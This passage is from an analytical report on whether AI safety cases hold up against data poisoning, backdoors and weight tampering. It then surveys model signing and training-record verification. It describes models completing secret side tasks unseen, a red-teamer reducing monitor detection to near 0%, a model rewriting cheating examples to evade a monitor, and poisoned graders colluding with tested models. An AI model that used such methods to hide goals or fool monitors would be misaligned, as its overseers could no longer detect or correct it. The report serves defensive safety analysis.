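The first claim is that a model trained by Anthropic's usual methods is unlikely to have a dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic's main evidence is that people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, very widely without seeing signs of such a goal. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 rate how much its training exercises might reward seeking power, and no score exceeded 18 out of 100. In separate research, small changes to the normal training process had not readily produced a subtly or consistently misaligned model.

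All of this evidence is about what the normal process produces, so it doesn't apply if an attacker has interfered with that process. Anthropic acknowledges that data poisoning or other sabotage of training could substantially change a model's alignment even if nothing else changed between two models, and says it "cannot rule them out definitively".

METR doubted that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6, even if no attacker was involved. After seeing private information about how the training had changed, it thought the two models might differ too much.

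#### The alignment assessment

The second claim is that Anthropic's alignment assessment "found no evidence" of dangerous, consistently pursued goals. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring of real use and outside testing. The claim covers only what the assessment found, so it would be equally true of a poisoned model that passed the same assessment. The safety case needs the stronger conclusion that the model has no such goals, which depends on both the origin assumption and the coverage assumption.

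Anthropic expects narrow misbehaviour, such as a backdoor from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". Its interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the model. Anthropic thinks they would probably have noticed a bad goal that was active in many contexts, but not one that was inactive in the contexts they studied. The rest of the argument therefore allows for rare, undiscovered misbehaviour.

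#### Inability to hide

The third claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide a dangerous goal from this assessment. One piece of evidence is SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model tries to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and a monitor could read the reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. It also made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, which suggests it couldn't keep up a deception over thousands of interactions.

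Anthropic had also tried its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated audit identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. But the researchers had used written instructions to produce that behaviour, which made the test easier than detecting a backdoor in the weights would be.

This claim depends on the origin assumption more than any other claim does. It concerns a model that must use its own skill to conceal a goal, and a model with a backdoor doesn't need that skill. For example, Larch's backdoor gives it nothing to conceal in a test that never mentions the contractor, so it can pass even if it is hopeless at deception.

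METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain", its lowest mark for any of the four claims. Its reasons, which were unrelated to tampering, were that the model might recognise that it was being tested and that the assessment had missed some misbehaviour METR knew of.

#### Limited hidden reasoning

The fourth claim is that Opus 4.6 can't carry out complicated plans without writing down its reasoning. Without written reasoning, the model could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, the model could solve about half of those that take 3.3 minutes. A model with that limit would have to work out a long sabotage plan in writing, where people or monitors could read it.

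An attacker could get round part of this because, as Anthropic points out, poisoned data may contain detailed instructions about which actions to take and how to coordinate them. Anthropic adds that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen, which seems right. Poisoning would therefore weaken the fourth claim but not refute it.

| Claim | Origin | Identity | Tools | Coverage |
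|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectations | Essential | Needed | Partly: a Claude model rated the training exercises | Needed: past use must have offered chances for sabotage |
| Nothing found in the assessment | Needed to infer that nothing is there | Needed | Essential: Claude models ran and graded many tests | Essential |
| Inability to hide | Essential | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Limited hidden reasoning | Partly: an attacker could supply a plan or hide an ability | Needed | Partly: software can check mathematics answers | Needed: mathematics must be a fair guide to sabotage |

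The four claims provide partly separate protection against a goal that emerged by accident, but they tend to fail together against a planted backdoor. Experience with earlier models doesn't apply, the assessment doesn't include the trigger, the model has nothing to hide, and the attacker has already done some of the planning. Because the claims share this weakness, they provide much less assurance than four independent ones would.

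### Human attackers and the security of the weights

Anthropic excludes threats in which deliberate harmful action by people plays a central role, which is reasonable for a document about what a model might do by itself. But if an insider planted a secret loyalty in Opus 4.6, the model might commit the same kinds of sabotage that the document analyses, and the threat would still be outside its scope. The "very low" estimate therefore leaves out part of the total risk of sabotage by the model.

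Anthropic also considered human attackers when discussing use by governments, and wrote that backdoors planted by adversaries are difficult to fully rule out. It knew of no successful attack of this kind and thought success unlikely, but it could see little of how governments used its models, which made realistic testing harder.

The assumption that the weights are still the ones the evaluators tested gets less attention. An appendix lists ten notable controls that protect the weights. Two of them, limits on outgoing network traffic and on where staff can store the weights, mainly prevent people from copying the file out. Most of the others restrict access, such as by requiring a second employee to approve requests and allowing only company-managed devices to log in. These would hinder tampering as well as theft. None of the ten verifies that the weights are unchanged since the evaluation.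 Anthropic may well make such checks, and it redacted some security details for safety reasons, but a reader can't count an unmentioned check as evidence.

Anthropic designed its security programme to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, along with unsophisticated insiders. The programme doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These insiders are best placed to alter the weights, and Anthropic says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

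The closest thing to evidence for the identity assumption is Anthropic's report that the behaviour of earlier models did not change in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, internal use and public use. If someone had replaced a whole model with a very different one, staff or customers would probably have noticed. They would be much less likely to notice a change that affected only one customer or one trigger.

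Anthropic requires a new assessment for nearly every newly fine-tuned model that will see wide use, except for very small "patch" runs. A patch must use less than 5% of the computation used to fine-tune the model already assessed, and Anthropic must have good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviour that matters. This rule works for honest updates, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a deliberate change can do, since fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards. An intruder also wouldn't submit the change for assessment.

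### Claude models as graders and monitors

The tools assumption matters throughout Anthropic's argument because Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier versions conducted or scored parts of the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the graders colluded with the tested model to hide its faults. In the most important settings, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, word searches or other methods that didn't depend on the graders' scores. They did not find many important misses or any sign that a grader had tampered with scores. They checked other tests much less, reading only a handful of SHADE-Arena transcripts.

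Researchers also ran small trials in which a Claude model, acting as a monitor, could overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself, and they saw nothing concerning. However, Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in those trials too, so the evidence that Claude is a trustworthy grader relied partly on Claude's own grading.

The human checks are good evidence that the grader isn't generally too lenient, but only weak evidence that it hasn't been poisoned like Bowers and colleagues' classifiers, because a grader poisoned that way would misjudge only transcripts that contained its trigger. Anthropic describes the danger as collusion between models and doesn't separately discuss a person corrupting the grader.

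The tested model and its graders are also related through their training data. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models had written, and those models had learned from the transcripts of still earlier ones. If an attacker planted a trigger in data that several generations used, a transcript containing it could cause the tested model to misbehave and the grader to approve. METR raises a similar possibility about Claude's work inside Anthropic, where a prompt that makes one copy misbehave might also work on the monitor watching it.

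Those monitors show how many Claude models can stand between an action and a human reader.

1. Opus 4.5 reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and system commands that Claude made for more than 90% of employees. It flagged around 10,000 cases a week.
2. Sonnet 4.5 removed common kinds of false alarm.
3. Sonnet 4.5 summarised what was left.
4. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

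In trials of the first step, Opus 4.5 caught 91% of 187 invented attacks in one set and at least 98% in two smaller sets. Anthropic had not evaluated the second step, the Sonnet 4.5 filter, in the same way, nor the whole process end to end. A fault in the filter could have hidden cases that Opus 4.5 had correctly flagged.

METR recommends that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews and have people verify their judgements. Its example is the check for training exercises that reward power-seeking, which failed to run on 4% of the exercises. A second model helps most if another company made it, because an insider at Anthropic probably couldn't have poisoned both.

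### The limits of METR's review

Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR learned from the answers, for example, that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments.

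Anthropic could also have blocked publication of the review under the terms of the pilot. METR says the only change it made for Anthropic was to reword one minor point, and that the information it removed did not support any major conclusion.

METR's published review does not discuss whether the weights Anthropic tested are the ones it serves, although one of METR's reasons for agreeing with the rating depends on this. METR writes that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That experience counts in favour of the tested model only if people were using that model. It also provides almost no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger ordinary users wouldn't type.

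When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not check for itself, including some about the model's training. An evaluator in that position can report what follows if the assurances are true, but its report isn't independent evidence that they are.

### Changes in Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic still could not definitively rule out poisoning, and the report listed the same ten security controls and still left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

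Anthropic became less confident in its defences against poisoned data. Both reports consider a scenario in which Claude poisons the training data of a later model. Anthropic rated its review of training data as a moderate protection against this in February and a weak one in April. It noted that data review is unlikely to stop someone who changes a small part of a dataset after the filters have run, or who targets the data used to train monitors, which Anthropic usually screens less strictly. A human attacker could exploit the same gaps.

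The February version had also argued that very subtle poison "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on clean data. METR objected that this wasn't obviously true and that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning. The published evidence is mixed. Draganov and colleagues' subtle attack needed poisoned data to make up a large share of the dataset, but in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data strengthened the hidden behaviour.

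For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also expects that a backdoor from poisoning would leave detectable signs in the training data or the training exercises. It tested part of its monitoring on datasets known to cause broad misalignment, and the monitor reliably detected all of them. It also had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to escape detection. A single rewrite never brought a serious example below the alarm threshold, but about 40% of the examples fell below it when the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits. An insider might have access to that feedback, although an outsider wouldn't.

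The April document also reports a failed audit, in which Anthropic's assessment missed one deliberately misaligned model that misbehaved only in conditions that the tests and trial use did not include. Monitoring of Claude's work did detect the model's harmful behaviour, and the training monitors detected the data that had produced it. This is a good argument for checking the data and monitoring the model in use, instead of relying on a test of the finished weights.

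But someone who knows how the monitors work can defeat them. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system, and the best human-devised strategy reduced detection to about 0%. Anthropic admits that its monitoring relies partly on secrecy. The monitoring would therefore work less well against a model poisoned by someone who knew the monitors' weaknesses, though Anthropic thinks such an attack is very unlikely.

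Anthropic's company-wide report of August 2026 distinguishes misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that somebody engineers, including by data poisoning, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One of the report's eight claims is that engineered misalignment poses a low risk, so the analysis can concentrate on the natural kind. This is an improvement because the assumption about where misalignment comes from is now stated as a claim that critics can challenge.

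thezvi does attack it. Part of Anthropic's argument, in the blogger's account, is that people who might plant a flaw would probably not intend a catastrophe. But someone could plant one for a limited purpose and cause much greater harm than they meant to. That objection is convincing. An insider who wanted only to help a favoured company could create a model that deceives its overseers in other matters too.

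The August document also describes a review that Anthropic conducts before using a new model internally. thezvi highlights the admission that the evidence at that stage comes mostly or entirely from older snapshots of the model. The identity assumption is then not strictly true, and the review depends on later training having changed nothing important.

| | Opus 4.6 report, February | Mythos Preview report, April | Company-wide report, August |
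|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate poisoning | Can't definitively rule it out | Can't definitively rule it out | Separate claim that engineered misalignment is a low risk |
| Review of training data, as protection against poisoning by Claude | Moderate | Weak | |
| Security of the weights | Sophisticated insiders out of scope | Sophisticated insiders out of scope | Same security level as before |
| Overall misalignment risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than before | Low |

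Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further than the company's safety cases. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, every leading developer show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. The developer's argument must account for "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models", and the controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The policy also recommends strong evidence that nobody has deliberately or accidentally trained the models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

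These recommendations are close to the origin and identity assumptions, but written as duties. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own plans for that stage include keeping detailed records of how it develops its models.

### The missing biological-weapons filters

A safety case can describe the wrong system even when there has been no attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered all of the company's models. It rated the risk that they would help individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive.

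The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but many of those companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker.

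The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual review process never received a record of the affected requests. Anyone looking for a problem would have had to go back to the raw conversations.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. That conclusion is probably right, but it is based on finding no such misuse, which depends on a Claude model having flagged the relevant conversations.

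Anthropic then revised its rating of February's risk from very low to low. It writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The discovery also made Anthropic think similar problems were more likely.

Nobody had tampered with the weights, but 50,000 people were using the model without the filters described in the safety case. METR had not reviewed the section containing this error. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research, and METR's earlier review concerned sabotage.

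A second mistake directly affected the argument about Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic wrote that it did not train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. This supported the claim that the written reasoning is informative. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in some training exercises. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6. Training may therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good, though Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made.

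Test software can fail in the same way. thezvi cites 141,006 test runs in which the model had unintended internet access. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old runs after a series of incidents at OpenAI.

All three mistakes were accidental, and at least one, the missing filters, went unnoticed for months. Someone who set out to hide a change would presumably be harder to catch. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these errors, and other developers may have similar ones they have not found or disclosed.

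### Other developers and the law

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an argument from inability, like Anthropic's third and fourth claims, so it could fail if someone had hidden an ability behind a trigger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 doesn't name the tested snapshot, so it doesn't establish the identity assumption.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe, in a published framework, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. These provisions do not require developers to prove that the released weights match the tested ones. Companies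 must report unauthorised modification of the weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Further training or access to new tools can give them such a reason, and the discovery of a missing filter could plausibly do so too. They also have to set a security goal that covers insider threats.

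Both sets of rules work best for changes that the developer knows about. If an engineer secretly alters the weights, the company won't know to publish a new transparency report or update its justification.

### An explicit integrity premise

A developer could add the missing assumptions to its safety case as a premise, with evidence for each part. For Larch, the premise might read as follows:

> Every copy of Larch that staff, contractors or customers can use runs the snapshot that the evaluators tested, with the filters and settings listed here, or a later version that we have retested. Nobody secretly influenced the training data or the weights before the test. Nobody tampered with the graders, monitors or test software. People with the following kinds of access could have made this premise false without our noticing.

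| Part of the premise | Evidence it would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No secret influence before the test | Records of the data and training steps, and of who could change them; searches for poison and planted behaviour | Poison that passes every search; an insider who can alter the records |
| Every copy runs the tested snapshot | A hash of the tested file, and proof that each server loaded a matching file | A backdoor already present in the tested file |
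| The listed filters and settings are active | A complete list of access routes, with regular test requests sent through each one | A route missing from the list; filters that fail only on a trigger |
| The graders and monitors are intact | Records for these models too; a second grader from another developer; people who check a random sample | Poison that both graders learned from the same public text |

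The third part is the easiest to check. A test of the weights could not have revealed that the filters were missing, but Anthropic would probably have found out within a day if it had sent a few plainly forbidden biology requests through the contractor platforms daily.

For the fourth part, a random sample is not enough. Suppose people regrade 300 of Larch's 10,000 test transcripts and find no mistakes. By the rule given earlier, they can be 95% confident that the grader misjudges fewer than about 1% of transcripts, but that could still be nearly 100. A poisoned grader would need to misjudge only the few that contain its trigger. A better check would be to regrade all 10,000 with another developer's model and have people read every transcript on which the two graders disagree.

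The last sentence of the premise requires the developer to name the people it hasn't defended against. If it can't defend against sophisticated insiders, it can give one risk rating that assumes the premise is true and another that allows for the chance that the premise is false. In the example at the start of this section, the first rating would be 1 in 10,000 and the second about 6 in 10,000.

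## Signatures and records of where a model came from

Two parts of the premise for Larch depend on good records. To show that every copy runs the tested snapshot, the developer needs a fingerprint of the tested file that nobody can replace without being noticed. To show that nobody secretly influenced the training, it needs a trustworthy record of how it made the weights. Tools for fingerprinting files are cheap and already in use, but most methods for proving how a model was made are still experimental.

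### From a hash to a signed test result

If Larch has 70 billion weights and stores each one in two bytes, its file is 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces the file to a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in standard text encoding, and their hashes begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

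Comparing a model's hash with the expected hash is useful only if the expected hash comes from a trustworthy source. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious model doesn't show that the model is harmless. If a website publishes both the model and its hash, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A digital signature protects against this because the intruder can't sign the new hash without the publisher's secret key.

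For Larch, the full chain would have four steps.

1. The evaluators compute the hash of Larch's file before the first test and again after the last.
2. They write a report containing the hash, the settings and the results, and sign it with their secret key.
3. Before loading Larch, each server computes the hash of its own copy.
4. The server checks the signature with the evaluators' public key, compares the hashes, and refuses to load the file if they differ.

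If everything matches, someone with the evaluators' key signed a report on a file with this hash, and the file on the server's disk had the same hash when the server read it. This is very strong evidence that the identity assumption holds for the stored file. The check would detect an engineer's retraining of the finished snapshot, and even an edit as small as Tanveer's change to Phi-2.

An unsafe model can still pass a signature check. If someone poisoned Larch's training data, the file was already compromised when the evaluators signed their report on it. Someone who steals the signing key can alter the weights and sign a new report, and dishonest evaluators can sign results from tests they never ran. An intruder can wait until the server has checked the file, then change the copy in memory or make the server load a different file. Detecting either change requires evidence from the hardware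 that runs the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, covers three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. A signature on a score shows who vouches for it, but the score may still be wrong. The coalition says customers should choose whom to trust and stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim. This works less well for backdoors, because a false claim that a model has none may never be discovered.

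CoSAI also advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

### Tools for signing models

A published model usually consists of many files, including settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Changing only the tokenizer could alter the model's behaviour without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing format therefore lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the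 OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format itself in June and described fields for training data and hardware as future additions.

Developers can sign models with their own long-lived keys, but a thief who copies such a key can use it until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, describes its alternative in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The training software proves its identity through a standard login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can still check them after the certificate expires.

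The log makes signatures visible, but the company has to notice any that a rogue insider makes in its name. According to Sigstore, this monitoring prevents insiders from releasing models in the company's name, though the log doesn't stop them from signing. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't expect. An attacker who takes over the account that requests certificates can also sign without stealing a key.

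Signing and checking a model adds little delay. Sigstore reports signing a 14-gigabyte model in 2.1 seconds and checking it in 1.8. At the same rate, Larch's 140 gigabytes would take about 20 seconds for each step, which is negligible for a model that may run for months.

### Which hubs and developers sign

NVIDIA is the clearest case of a company adopting model signing. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature on an entry for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that NVIDIA published the file, but it isn't a statement from Meta about the original weights.

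NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so a model tampered with before signing would still have a valid signature. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from its own service. Someone who took over that service could in principle replace all three without being detected, unless the user already had a trusted copy of the certificate.

The evidence for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Kaggle as a hub that has integrated model signing, but describes only a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity. This makes it harder for a stranger to pose as a company such as Meta, but it can't show whether the file was compromised before upload.

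Sigstore designed its software so that other hubs, such as Hugging Face, could integrate it. Google (2025) writes that signatures let users verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. This is true only if the developers sign the model before anyone can tamper with it and the application checks the signature when it loads the model. Customers can't run this check on models such as Claude, because they never receive the weights.

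### Why signing a compressed copy isn't enough

A signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people run. Whoever makes a compressed copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai explain that someone who planted a backdoor during compression could sign the result just as easily. The signature would show who made the copy, but not that it was made faithfully from the signed original. Checking that requires repeating the compression and comparing the hashes.

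Ordinary software can be rebuilt bit for bit on a large scale. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, continuously tests this, and more than 96% of its packages for one common type of processor came out identical when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting, which controls how calculations round, made compressed models identical across the two types of processor they tested. The setting changed a standard measure of prediction quality by 0.06%, a difference that could be due to chance.

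Some compression tools first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. This step, called calibration, is harder to repeat. When Liu and Tsai repeated it with the same text, they got slightly different estimates, which changed 141 of the 335 tables of numbers in the compressed model. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

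Accepting an approximate match could let tampering go undetected. In one set of tests, evenly scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for legitimate variation, and a targeted edit escaped detection.

### Build records and component lists

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how it was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording that, and Google (2023) describes its records as information about what is in a piece of software and how it was built. For Larch, such a record might list the version of the training program, the account that started it, the datasets it read, and the hash of the file it produced. If an engineer secretly retrained Larch on another machine, the new file would have no matching record.

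A related project, in-toto, provides a common format for statements about files and the steps that produced them. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore uses an in-toto statement to hold the claim, an envelope to add the signature, and an outer bundle to add the certificate or key needed to check that signature. OpenSSF Model Signing uses the same kind of statement for its list of hashes. Sigstore also shows how to create SLSA records for models through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

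A machine-readable list of a model's components is often called an AI bill of materials, and SPDX and CycloneDX are two standard formats for it. Maruseac (2025) proposes combining these lists with signatures and SLSA records, so that a company could find every model trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned.

That search would work only if developers had listed their training datasets, and most don't. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, of which only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata and 29.6% had the model they came from listed. These listings are also unverified claims by the uploader. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current approaches lack an efficient way to cryptographically link signed claims about training data to the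 resulting model.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

An auditor could in theory repeat the whole training run and compare the final weights. This would take as much computation as the original run, and the weights would probably differ even if the developer had been honest, because small rounding differences between machines affect each update and carry over into later ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that hardware noise prevents any two runs from ending with exactly the same weights. Most practical methods therefore repeat short parts of the run and accept a close match.

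#### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step method meant to let developers prove that they did the work of training a model, for example to settle a dispute about who owns it.

1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used in each update, and hashes of those examples.
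2. The checker confirms that the starting weights look random or come from a model with its own valid proof.
3. The checker measures how far the weights moved between snapshots and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
4. For each selected move, the checker starts from the earlier snapshot, repeats the updates, and compares the result with the later snapshot. The proof passes if the distance is always below a set tolerance.

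The extra computation during training is small because developers save snapshots anyway, but a thousand snapshots of Larch would take 140 terabytes of storage.

Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found weaknesses in the method. Choi and colleagues describe two ways to fake a proof. A cheater can choose starting weights that pass as random but are already close to the final ones, or can construct or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights as intended.

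The method is also poorly suited to detecting backdoors. Because it checks the largest changes to the weights, an attacker has a reason to keep malicious changes small, and changes below the tolerance could pass even if the auditor checked them. Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with cheats who wanted to avoid the cost of training, but an insider who plants a backdoor may be willing to pay for the whole run.

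#### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues tried to verify which data a developer had used to train a model. In their method, the developer gives the checker the data, the code and the saved snapshots of the model.

The developer must first compute a random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different order, so the developer can't later invent a cleaner dataset that fits the same snapshots. Deriving the seed this way should also hinder Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor, which requires the attacker to control the random weights.

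The checker then uses the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just seen. For an example *d* and a snapshot *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*

If the developer used *d* between the ninth and tenth snapshots, the score should jump at the tenth. Testing 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original run, plus the compute needed to retrain any suspicious segments.

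In experiments on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, these checks exposed a record that combined two training runs and another that contained invented snapshots. Undeclared data was harder to find, because a checker can't test whether the model has memorized examples the checker doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% undeclared code to one of the run's 18 segments, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

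That addition was about 0.3% of the whole run's data. The share of poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models was more than 1,000 times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training and which generates its data during training.

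#### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training update instead of taking occasional snapshots. For each update, it stores a compact fingerprint of the weights, along with hashes of the data and the training program's internal state. Each signed entry depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

The software also repeats a random sample of updates, about 1% in the experiments, during training on the developer's own machines, so an outside checker doesn't need to reproduce the run on different hardware. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

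If an attacker falsifies *k* updates, a 1% check has a 0.99^*k* chance of missing all of them, which is about 8% for 250 updates and 99% for one. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly across the run, and the system almost always detected amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. An attacker who concentrated the poison in a few updates would be harder to catch, though the poison might be less effective.

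These methods test whether the declared data produced the weights, not whether that data is safe. If Larch's declared data includes the poisoned files about the contractor, a fully accurate record will still pass. If someone later finds one of those files, an investigator can use a Training Witnesses record to check whether the run included it.

### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a developer can use cryptography to prove that it carried out every training step correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes such proofs, in which the developer first commits to fixed data and weights and then proves each update. Adapter training is the natural place to start, because most of the model stays unchanged.

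Proving training updates still takes far too long for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million weights. Larch has 7,000 times as many. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each update could take nearly two hours, and a run of 18,000 updates, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, could take about four years to prove.

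Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this work by proving something narrower. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some texts, and the developer then proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, generating a proof for the operations covered took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it is closer to a behavioural test whose score the developer can't fake, and it doesn't show which data shaped the weights. It would help an evaluator who doubts the developer's reported results, but would miss any backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the auditor's texts.

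### The software that writes the record

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why inspecting source code isn't enough. He showed how to alter a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program.

Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the altered compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source code, and every compiler built from it with the altered one would still be malicious.

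Training records have the same weakness. Suppose an attacker alters the program that loads Larch's training data so that it gives the training program a poisoned batch but gives the logging program the hash of the clean batch it replaced. The log then contains a false entry, even though its signatures are valid and its chain is unbroken. Repeating the update with the same loader could reproduce the false entry, whereas a separately built loader would expose it.

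In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted malicious code while the company's own system was building an update, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, which isn't quite accurate.

Liu and Sharma's system also depends on its tools. The fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the record. They describe it as an engineering assumption that the developer can't forge, copy or modify this program. That assumption may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it would be a bold one to make about a government or a senior insider at an AI company. A slower version could use cryptographic proofs instead.

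A false record is harder to produce if separate teams run the training, the logging and the repeat checks with separately built tools, because an attacker then has to corrupt all three consistently. Keeping a copy of the latest log entry outside the company would stop insiders from rewriting the whole chain of log entries undetected.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where training data came from, but consider these defences significantly underdeveloped. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027. AI systems would search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI models. One stated purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training.

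In the version dated May 5, 2026, this was still a goal, and Anthropic reported no progress on it. In the same update, Anthropic postponed part of a separate security research project from May to September. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so even if it meets the January deadline, the records may be ready barely in time.

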